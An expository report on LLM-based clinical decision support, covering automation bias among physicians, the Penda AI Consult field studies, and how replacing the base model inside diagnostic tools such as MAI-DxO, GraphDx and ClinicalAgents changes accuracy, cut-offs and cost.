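
### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to Sánchez.

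*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included checking AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. One group received the original recommendations, while the other received a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

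The group with correct advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Because only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large, or 28 points, assuming the two groups did equally well on the others. Only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation may have been even larger.

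The trial compared wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so some of the 14 points may be the benefit that physicians missed when they didn't get the correct recommendation. The trial also had no untrained group, so it does not show that the course was useless, only that wrong advice could still mislead these physicians after 20 hours of training.

Experience does not fully protect clinicians against wrong suggestions either. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

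These figures cannot predict how radiologists would behave in a clinic, because real products are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40 and no patient's care was at stake. The radiologists might also have done as badly with wrong advice from a person. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians lost about as much accuracy when the same wrong advice appeared to come from a human expert.

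In other studies, clinicians reviewed the output more effectively. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, Google's experimental medical AI. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, but often described them as mild. In one case, AMIE mentioned a feature of a heart scan that the scan report did not explicitly state. The cardiologists identified most of the hallucinations, which they were well placed to do because the task was in their own specialty. Their assessments with AMIE had fewer errors overall than those without it.

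Less experienced physicians may benefit more from the tool, but they also depend more on it being right. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions improved diagnosis by less experienced physicians but not by specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the gain, and having the model reason step by step did not restore it.

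*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) looked for automation bias in real consultations. If physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of physicians who worked without it. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets of notes, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it also means the study detected no improvement in those decisions.

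### Omissions and silent tools

Clinicians find omissions, such as the missing penicillin reaction, harder to spot than wrong statements, and a tool that raises no concern may also make them less watchful. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The drop is large, although the study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

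Fluent text creates a similar problem. Patil and colleagues warn that an AI-written visit note may leave out relevant negatives (symptoms the patient said were absent) or blur the order of events. The clinician who was in the room might remember what is missing, but a colleague who reads the note a month later can't tell that anything is.

Acceptance rates are a poor measure of such omissions. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 studies of AI-written imaging reports. In one large chest X-ray study, experts accepted 70.5% of the AI reports and 73.3% of the radiologists' reports. Findings were missing from 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists'. The AI reports were only slightly worse, but the acceptance rate can be high even when many findings are missed, whoever writes the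 report. Huang and colleagues judged none of the 101 studies to have a low risk of bias.

The green checkmark in Penda's AI Consult is another example of silence that a clinician could misread. Korom and colleagues compared the tool's last color in each visit with the independent physicians' ratings:

| Last color | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
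| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colors are informative, since errors were more than twice as common after red as after green. But the physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended in green. Some of these may be disagreements between doctors, because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error. Even so, a clinician who treats green as approval of the plan would be relying on it too much.

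### Advice that is quick to check

The most convincing benefits of AI assistance come from tasks in which a clinician can check the output at a glance. In a Swedish mammography trial with 105,934 participants, described by Sánchez, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 people screened and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI. In a trial of 685 colonoscopies, doctors found a precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients when software marked suspicious spots on the screen, compared with 40.4% without it.

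The AI systems in the screening trials are not LLMs, but their success suggests that output may help doctors more when it is easy to check. A marked spot tells the doctor where to look, and checking it takes seconds. A diagnosis in fluent prose is much harder to check, because the doctor has to redo most of the reasoning. Sánchez suggests that this difference explains why the results of the screening trials contrast with those of the trial by Goh and colleagues, but no study has tested this directly.

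In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), physicians diagnosed published image cases with GPT-4's help, and their accuracy depended on the format of its explanation. Sánchez warns that an explanation generated after the answer can increase trust without helping the reader distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### The work of correcting drafts

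Drafting replies to patients seems an ideal use for an LLM, since a clinician reads every reply before it goes out. But reading and correcting take time. Suppose that a doctor needs 120 seconds to write a reply and 40 seconds to read a draft, and that a bad draft takes another 150 seconds to fix. If 30% of drafts are bad, the tool reduces the average time to 85 seconds. If 60% are bad, it increases it to 130. (These figures are invented too.)

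*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) cites a pilot that found no measurable reduction in workload from drafted replies in the widely used Epic record system. It also cites a study in which drafts often needed substantial revision, particularly when they gave patients bad news.

Doctors who save time by reading AI output less carefully can let errors reach patients. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians handled patient messages with AI drafts, some of which contained planted errors. The physicians sent more than a third of the erroneous drafts unedited.

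Results for imaging reports are mixed. In a study of brain scans that Huang and colleagues describe, AI assistance shortened reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, but using it to draft the report's conclusion increased editing time. Software that listens to visits and writes the notes has a better record. Griot and colleagues cite a rollout to more than 7,000 doctors at Kaiser Permanente, a US health system, that saved an estimated one minute per visit. They also note that no study had measured how such software affects error rates or patients' health. Without that evidence, it is unclear how much of the saved time came from faster writing and how much from hasty checking.

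### How Penda changed its clinics to fit the tool

AI Consult reverses the usual roles. The clinician makes a plan, the tool checks it, and the clinician decides whether to accept the criticism. This protects the clinician's independent judgment, but correct criticism helps only if the clinician acts on it. In Penda's audit of 100 cases from the tool's first version, reviewers rated 85 of the responses 4 or 5 out of 5 and none as harmful, but clinicians often did not act on good advice.

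Timing was one reason. While developing the second version, Penda first ran checks when the patient moved to another room, such as the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to change it. Penda therefore ran the checks as soon as the clinician finished a field in the record. This helped only if clinicians typed during the visit. Some usually wrote their notes afterwards, when the patient might already have the medicine, so Penda coached them to change that habit.

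Penda also ran into smaller issues that would not appear in a test of GPT-4o alone. Early versions of the tool showed nothing when a check found no problems, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Penda added the green checkmark to tell them they could continue. In testing, closing one red alert could trigger another check of an unfinished note, which produced another red alert. After launch, responses slowed because so many clinicians were using the tool at once, and engineers had to rebuild part of it to bring the average response time below three seconds.

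Penda measured clinicians' response with the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last output in any category was red. The tool also ran in the background for the comparison group, without showing its alerts, so Penda could calculate the rate for both groups. At first, it was 35% to 40% in each, which suggests that seeing the alerts changed very little.

In March 2025, after a month of use, Penda began a campaign to change this. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others, managers discussed real cases where an alert had improved care, and every clinician with access was shown their own left-in-red rate and how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

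The effect on errors grew as well:

| Relative reduction in errors | First month | After the campaign began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. The base model was the same in both periods, so a better model cannot explain the larger reductions later. The campaign probably contributed, but Penda was also adjusting the prompts and fixing the slow responses during the first month, and clinicians were still learning to use the tool. The study cannot separate these causes.

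Responding to alerts took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At 1,000 visits a day, an extra 3.4 minutes per visit would add about 57 hours of clinicians' time each day. The gap was largest in visits with many checks, which fits Korom and colleagues' view that clinicians spent the extra time revising their work.

Twelve patient safety reports from the study period describe individual cases that the averages can hide. Seven came from the group with the tool. In three of those, the tool had raised alerts that might have prevented or reduced the harm. One concerned an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who died. The tool had recommended oxygen, but red alerts were not yet reliably visible, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. In three other reports, the tool missed the problem, in one case a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.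 The comparison group also had three cases in which an alert hidden from the clinician might have helped if it had been shown, including the death of a young adult with chest pain. Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

### What the randomized trial found about alerts

The randomized trial began on April 22, 2025, four days after the first study ended. Agweyu and colleagues used no incentives or enforcement to get clinicians to follow the tool's advice, because they wanted to measure its effect in routine care. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

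Their review of 1,000 red alerts is the best available measurement of how clinicians treat such a tool's advice. Experts considered 918 of the alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232. At most 82 of the 232 rejected alerts were neutral, unsafe or inappropriate, so clinicians rejected at least 150 (16%) of the 918 that experts considered safe and appropriate.

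This suggests a 2% rate of overruling correct advice may be far too low for some tools. The comparison is not exact, because a clinician who rejects an alert keeps the original plan, which may still be acceptable. But the experts judged the clinician's response to the alert unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. In this setting, clinicians seem to have failed to use good advice much more often than they followed bad advice.

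In the trial, experts rated 2,000 visit records and scored treatment plans, diagnoses and notes higher with the tool. But the experts saw only what clinicians wrote, and the tool encourages clinicians to write more. Near the end of the earlier study, typical notes were about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A fuller note can make the same care look better, so some of the improvement may reflect better records rather than better treatment.

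The trial found no significant difference in these more specific measures of care: correct antibiotic use for fever, diagnosis or treatment of high blood pressure, and detection of malnutrition in children. Clinicians with the tool prescribed slightly cheaper antibiotics, saving about 15 US cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents. The difference in visit length largely disappeared, with a median of 11 minutes in both groups, although visits with the tool were still slightly longer overall.

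Treatment failed within 14 days in only about 2% of patients, which left little room for better decisions to reduce failures. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them regular feedback, so the tool might help more in a clinic without such a program. Hospitalizations and deaths matter most, but the trial had only 33, and Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

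Patients' own reports are not an easy substitute. In the first study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said in a follow-up call eight days later that they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered the call. Patients given an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they were satisfied to get the medicine they wanted.

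### Skills after months with a tool

A tool can also change how clinicians work before it gives any advice. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first output was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw its alerts, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those who did not. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. Some may only have learned which details to include in a note to avoid a red output.

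Evidence from colonoscopy suggests the opposite. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had started using AI to find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, these doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. A change in the patients or the season could also explain the drop, so this is only an early warning.

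AI Consult comments after a clinician has committed to a decision, whereas the colonoscopy software marks a spot while the doctor is looking for it. Forming an opinion first may help clinicians keep their skills, and Sánchez proposes it as the better way to use AI. However, no trial has compared how the two approaches affect clinicians' skill without AI.

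## Replacing the base model inside a fixed tool

Penda fitted its prompts, alerts and clinicians' habits to a tool that ran on GPT-4o. Developers have released many models since, so an organization with such a tool must eventually decide whether to replace its base model with a newer or cheaper one. If nothing else changes, the effect of replacing model A with model B, in the earlier notation, is S(B,c) − S(A,c).

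Several research teams have run the same diagnostic software on different models. Some found that the software reduced the differences between models. In one test, however, it widened the gap from 2 percentage points to 25.

### MAI-DxO and its 304 cases

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) introduced a test called SDBench and orchestration software called MAI-DxO. SDBench turns 304 difficult teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into consultations. The system under test starts with a few sentences describing a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding near a tonsil. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

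A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only when the system asks for it. If the system orders a test that the published case does not mention, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant to the diagnosis. A third model grades the final diagnosis, and the software adds up the price of the tests and visits.

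MAI-DxO has a single base model play five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that would best separate them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper alternatives and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little.
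- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The comparison was the same model with a short prompt that explained only how to ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis. For OpenAI's o3, the results were:

| Setup | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with the short prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO | 81.9% | $4,735 |
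| o3 in MAI-DxO with a spending limit | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels whose answers a final panel combines | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The standard version's gain of 3.3 points is about ten cases and could be due to chance, but the 40% reduction in cost is too large to be. In one case, the patient had drunk hand sanitizer in the hospital. With the short prompt, o3 listed antibiotic toxicity as the suspected cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. Within MAI-DxO, o3 included toxins among the possible causes from the start, generated a question for the patient about hand sanitizer, and gave the right diagnosis at a cost of $795.

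The team developed MAI-DxO mainly on GPT-4.1, then ran the same software on models from six families (OpenAI's, Gemini, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama). The models' accuracy rose by an average of 11 points, and weaker models gained the most. The gains were statistically significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini, which had less room to improve.

MAI-DxO helped every model that Nori and colleagues tested, but this does not make the models interchangeable inside it. GPT-4o scored 49.3% with the short prompt, so it would have had to gain 32.6 points, about three times the average gain, to match o3 in MAI-DxO. They suggest that software of this kind spares health systems from having to "version chase" each new model, which goes further than their results.

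### MAI-DxO on three other models

In *GraphDx*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested MAI-DxO against their own system. They used three open-weight models that were not in Microsoft's test: DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and Llama-3.3. Half of the 400 cases came from an extended version of MedQA and half from MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records. A language model played the patient, and each consultation could last up to 20 turns.

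In GraphDx, the base model extracts findings from the conversation, and ordinary code compares them with a stored map of diseases, symptoms and tests. The code ranks the possible diagnoses and suggests what to ask or test next, and the model then decides. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the diagnosis scored at least 8 out of 10.

| Cases | Base model | Model alone | In MAI-DxO | In GraphDx |
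|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8 | 75.0 | 88.7 |
| MedQA | Kimi-K2 | 66.8 | 64.0 | 93.2 |
| MedQA | Llama-3.3 | 65.7 | 50.3 | 88.3 |
| | Gap between best and worst | 2.1 | 24.7 | 4.9 |
| MIMIC-IV | DeepSeek-V3 | 56.8 | 45.0 | 83.0 |
| MIMIC-IV | Kimi-K2 | 54.2 | 45.0 | 79.3 |
| MIMIC-IV | Llama-3.3 | 50.3 | 30.8 | 82.2 |
| | Gap between best and worst | 6.5 | 14.2 | 3.7 |

MAI-DxO improved the results in only one of the six comparisons, DeepSeek-V3 on MedQA. It also increased the cost of tests in five of the six. With Llama-3.3 on MedQA, the share of diagnoses rated harmful rose from 12.5% to 42.3%.

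If a hospital running MAI-DxO switched its base model from DeepSeek-V3 to Llama-3.3, it would expect to lose 2.1 points based on the MedQA results for the models alone. The loss inside MAI-DxO was 24.7 points, so the interaction between model and tool accounts for the other 22.6.

Tan and colleagues think MAI-DxO's instructions are too complicated for less capable models. The length of the consultations fits this explanation. Llama-3.3 took about 4 turns on its own but about 17 in MAI-DxO, so some of its consultations probably reached the limit of 20. But a lack of ability can't explain everything, because MAI-DxO improved DeepSeek-V3's results on MedQA but worsened them on the hospital records. The researchers suggest that irrelevant details in real notes disrupted the panel's debate.

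This test used different models and cases from Microsoft's, so it doesn't refute Microsoft's results. It also comes from a rival team, which had little reason to adapt MAI-DxO to the new setting. The team used Llama-3.3 to grade the diagnoses, and medical experts who reviewed 365 of the consultations agreed with its pass-or-fail grades in 94.8% of them. Still, a drop of 15 to 20 points for one model is hard to reconcile with the idea that such software works with almost any model.

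### ClinicalAgents on four models

In *Clinical Agents*, Ge, Hu and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results for their own software, ClinicalAgents. It takes a case through five stages: referral to a department, test ordering, interpretation of the results, diagnosis and treatment. If evidence for a diagnosis is missing, it can return the case to an earlier stage. It also keeps a running record of the patient and searches guidelines and past cases.

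The team ran 2,023 cases on four base models, with and without the software. On a scale of 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst models' scores shrank from 0.107 without the software to 0.078 with it.

Those averages are not fully comparable, because two of the models cannot read images and skipped one of the six measures. Averaging only the five measures that apply to all four models gives this:

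| Base model | Alone | In ClinicalAgents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.457 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.460 | 0.498 | 0.038 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.432 | 0.493 | 0.060 |
| HuaTuoGPT-o1-7B | 0.345 | 0.433 | 0.088 |
| Gap between best and worst | 0.115 | 0.084 | |

The gap still narrowed, but mostly because HuaTuoGPT, a small medical model, improved a lot. Among the three large models, the gap hardly changed (0.028 without the software and 0.024 with it).

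On its own, the open-weight Qwen model scored 0.003 higher than GPT-5.2, the only commercial model of the four. In ClinicalAgents, Qwen scored 0.019 lower, a gap about a third the size of the improvement the software had made to GPT-5.2's score. A hospital that replaced GPT-5.2 with Qwen because the two were equally good on their own would therefore have lost some accuracy in the tool. GPT-5.2 was the study's default model, so the prompts may suit it best.

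The open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen both scored higher in ClinicalAgents than GPT-5.2 did alone, and GPT-5.2 in ClinicalAgents scored higher still. Good software can therefore help an open-weight model outperform a commercial model used without it.

*Mapis* (2025) describes a similar experiment with a tool for diagnosing polycystic ovary syndrome. The tool's accuracy was 91.76% with GPT-4.1 and 88.24% with the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, a difference of 3.5 percentage points, although the developers credit the software for the high scores.

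### When software narrows the gap between models

Software can narrow the gap by doing work that the weaker model does badly. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) takes this approach furthest. Its software, AgentScore, uses a language model to develop short checklists that clinicians can apply without a computer. One checklist estimates whether an intensive care patient will need drugs to support blood pressure. The patient gets a point for each of four findings, such as being on a ventilator, and two points mean high risk.

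The language model proposes rules. Fixed code then tests each rule on patient data and discards those that predict poorly or nearly duplicate another rule. The model also screens out rules that make no medical sense and suggests combinations of up to six rules, but the code measures how well each combination works and sets the number of points that counts as high risk.

The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The full system averaged 0.71 over eight prediction tasks. When a language model wrote the checklists without the code's checks, the average was 0.59. GPT-5 gave the best results in the full system, but GPT-4o and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2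 did nearly as well.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that a strong model proposes a useful rule in 10% of rounds and a weak model proposes it in only 5%. If AgentScore's 100 rounds are independent, even the weak model has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of proposing the rule at least once. The code can then identify the rule as useful, whichever model proposed it. But the code can't select a rule that the model never proposes.

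The finished checklist doesn't use a language model, so replacing the model later doesn't affect patients unless someone builds a new checklist.

Software that needs the model to get many steps right in a row has the opposite effect. If a consultation fails when any of 15 replies breaks the instructions, a model that follows them in 99% of replies would complete 86% of consultations, while one that follows them in 95% would complete 46%. The gap grows from 4 percentage points per reply to 40 per consultation. Real software can retry failed replies, but a similar build-up of errors may have affected Llama-3.3 in MAI-DxO.

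ClinicalAgents falls between these two cases. Its software controls when to go back a stage, but it relies on the base model to detect missing evidence and report its confidence. The base model also has to interpret scans itself. On the measure that includes interpreting images, GPT-5.2's lead over Qwen grew slightly, from 0.036 to 0.043.

### Output formats, tool calls and refusals

Some replacements fail for reasons unrelated to medical knowledge. The short prompt in SDBench requires the model to mark each test and question with tags and never to mix the two in one turn. GraphDx requires its base model to return only two labeled fields. If a new model adds a friendly opening sentence, software that checks the format strictly may reject the whole reply, even if the diagnosis is correct.

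*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* reports how well 12 models answered yes-or-no questions about the notes of patients with interstitial lung disease. Seven were about as accurate as specialists, but two newer models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro, did worse than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The researchers suspect that the newer models' training conflicted with the prompt's strict rules about output. If so, a developer who switches to a newer model might fix the problem by rewriting a few lines of the prompt.

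Tool calls can fail in a similar way. To order a test or search a guideline, the model must choose the right function and fill in its fields correctly. MAI-DxO needs Dr. Checklist partly because models sometimes invent names for tests. Even valid calls can lead to different results with different models, as in the guideline study, where the same search tools helped GPT-5 but hurt GPT-4.1.

Models also differ in which questions they refuse, and refusals lowered some models' scores in the early MedHELM tests. Inside a tool, the effect of a refusal depends on how the software handles it. If a tool like AI Consult treated any reply without a warning as "no concerns", the clinician would see a green checkmark for a case that the model had declined to assess.

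### Prompts written for another model

A prompt can also stop working well when the model is replaced, without causing any visible error. Researchers usually study this with automatic prompt optimization, in which software repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the version that scores best on one model. They then test that prompt on other models. Most of these tests are not medical, and their results are mixed.

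*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that, in a test of 11 models on a reasoning task, prompts optimized for one model lowered the others' accuracy by an average of 1.4% compared with their original prompts. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports more favorable results. Of 49 prompt transfers between models, 31 improved results on chess puzzles, 16 made them worse and two made no difference. One prompt optimized for a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.49% to 17.59%.

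Two other studies found that improvements made for one model only partly transferred to others. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimized for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama-3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and they sometimes did worse than the original prompt. In *APO-DD* (2026), some changes that consistently helped Qwen3.5-9B untangle overlapping conversations lowered Gemma-4-12B's score.

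Complete failure seems to be rare but possible. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes prompts that software shortened for each of six models, cutting as much as it could while the prompt still worked on that model. Most of these prompts also worked on the other models, but at a temperature of zero, the one shortened for Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five others.

Rules about behavior may carry over more reliably. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports that moving agents between three models changed how often they followed their rules by only 0.7 to 3.3 points. But all three models followed the rules more than 93% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

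The medical evidence is thinner. *Extracting TNFi switching reasons and trajectories from real-world data* used a prompt chosen for GPT-4 with older open-weight models to identify why patients had changed arthritis drugs, based on their notes. The models' average scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.52 out of 1. The prompt may have suited them poorly, or they may have been bad at the task with any prompt, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations. *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms* compared several prompting methods on 12 open-weight models. No method was best for all of them, although most of the differences were small.

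A developer who replaces a model can probably keep most of the prompt, but some of it may no longer help. The parts that set a boundary, such as the one between Penda's yellow and red alerts, are the most likely to need changing.

### Similar AUCs and different alarms

*Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers* (Marks, Gibney and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a boundary can move. The study tested whether models could help doctors find emergency visits in which staff should have made the correct diagnosis sooner. Physicians first reviewed the records and agreed on the right answers. The researchers developed a prompt with Claude Sonnet 4 and ran it unchanged on six models. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer and a probability.

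The first group contained 191 patients who were admitted within 72 hours of going home. Physicians found 21 missed diagnoses among them. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | AUC | Records flagged | Missed diagnoses found, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.73 | 93 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.68 | 87 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.70 | 65 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 0.66 | 69 | 12 |
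| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.69 | 45 | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.65 | 38 | 9 |

Replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6 would cut the number of flagged records from 93 to 45 but increase the number of missed diagnoses that the tool overlooks from 3 to 11. At the physicians' typical pace of five minutes per record, reviewing the flagged records would take less than 4 hours instead of almost 8. A quality team could easily mistake the shorter review time for an improvement, and a buyer might consider the models roughly equivalent because the AUCs do not differ significantly from Claude Sonnet 4's.

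Two models with similar AUCs can produce such different results because the AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Suppose the old model gives four patients probabilities of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, and the new model gives them 60%, 45%, 30% and 15%. The ranking is the same, so the AUC is too. But with a cut-off of 50%, the old model flags two patients and the new one flags only one.

The remedy is to choose a new cut-off for each model, which requires the tool to record a probability or score as well as a verdict. In the second group of 97 patients, who had moved from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours, GPT-5 had by far the best AUC (0.82), but its yes-or-no verdicts found only 6 of 18 missed diagnoses. With a lower cut-off on its probabilities, it would have found at least 15, and physicians would have had to read 54 of the 97 records. This result is somewhat optimistic because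 the researchers used the same records to choose the cut-off and to measure its performance.

The best cut-off also depends on the patients. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 found 86% of the missed diagnoses in the first group and 56% in the second. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend setting the cut-off separately for each group. They also suggest that the prompt and workflow may matter as much as the base model. That is plausible, but their results can't show it because they tested only one prompt. That prompt may also have favored Claude Sonnet 4, since they had corrected its wording after seeing that model's mistakes.

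### Changed answers behind a stable average

Even when accuracy stays the same after a replacement, the new model may be wrong about different patients. Suppose the replacement corrects g wrong answers and spoils b right ones, out of n answers in total. Accuracy then changes by (g − b)/n. If 50 answers out of 1,000 improve and 50 get worse, accuracy stays the same, although 100 patients would get better or worse advice than before. MAI-DxO's net gain of ten cases with o3 could similarly consist of ten improvements and no losses, or 30 improvements and 20 losses.

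In *Surrogate Fidelity*, giving a model a prompt written for another model changed almost 10% of its answers, even though average accuracy barely changed. The model stayed the same, so replacing it too could easily change more answers.

Agreement with doctors can hide errors too. In the emergency department study, GPT-5 mini agreed with the physicians more than any other model did, and almost as much as the physicians agreed with one another. But it also detected the fewest missed diagnoses, including only 1 of the 18 in the intensive care group. Since 249 of the 288 visits had no missed diagnosis, a model that nearly always answers "no" will usually agree with the doctors.

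The choice of test cases can hide other changes. SDBench contains no healthy patients, so it can't show whether a new model would start diagnosing diseases in people who have none. The hospital records in the *GraphDx* test are more realistic, but a language model still plays the patient, and real patients are vaguer and less consistent.

None of these experiments measured what clinicians do after the model changes. Clinicians may have learned, for example, that the old model tends to miss drug interactions, and check for those themselves. If the new model handles interactions well but often gets children's doses wrong, clinicians will keep checking interactions rather than children's doses, and more of the tool's errors could reach patients even if it makes fewer overall.

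## Running an open-weight model in the hospital

When a hospital replaces a commercial model with an open-weight one that runs on its own machines, it rarely changes only the base model. It also takes over the hardware, the connections to other services and the maintenance, and each of these can change how well the tool works. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 820 hospitals in China had deployed DeepSeek's open-weight models by May 2025.

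### Why hospitals consider it

The main reason for a hospital to run an open-weight model itself is to keep patient records inside its own network. Some hospitals have no other option. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, tested models at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland, where regulations prevent staff from sending patient data to outside services. Other hospitals can protect data by using commercial models through a private cloud arrangement, like the one at the hospital system that Unell and colleagues studied.

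In *Open-Source AI Matches Top Proprietary LLM in Solving Tough Medical Cases*, Gaige quotes Thomas Buckley, a Harvard doctoral student, who expects many administrators and physicians to prefer a local model even when they trust the outside company. Buckley also points out that a hospital can train an open-weight model further on its own data. A downloaded model also stays the same until the hospital replaces it, even if the vendor changes its prices or products.

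Whether a local model saves money depends mostly on how much the hospital uses it. Griot and colleagues built an assistant into the Epic record system at Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, using Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-235B. The server cost $400,000 and can handle about two requests per second. Over five months in 2025, staff sent the assistant 20,225 messages, or about 127 a day. Even if each message triggered several requests, the server would need only a few minutes to process a day's messages. If the server lasted five years and ran only the assistant, its purchase price alone would be about $2.30 per conversation. Saint-Luc spreads the cost by also using the server for clinical coding and research. Griot and colleagues estimate that a hospital could run a smaller model on hardware costing less than $50,000.

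Commercial models can be very cheap by comparison. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, paid less than one US cent per answer for GPT-4.1. To run MedGemma, Google's open-weight medical model, they rented a server at $2.50 an hour. Keeping that server on for a month would cost $1,800, enough for more than 230,000 answers from GPT-4.1. (Questions about a complete patient record would cost more, because the model has to read much more text.)

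Some open-weight models also produce far more text before they answer. In Warner and colleagues' tests, GLM 4.7 scored highest of the open-weight models on questions with checkable answers but used more than five times as many tokens as GPT-5.2. GLM 4.7 cost more per question than the cheapest of the leading commercial models, even with graphics processors priced at only $2 an hour.

### Model size, precision and speed

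To run quickly, a model's weights have to fit in the memory of the graphics processors. The memory they need, in gigabytes, is roughly:

billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
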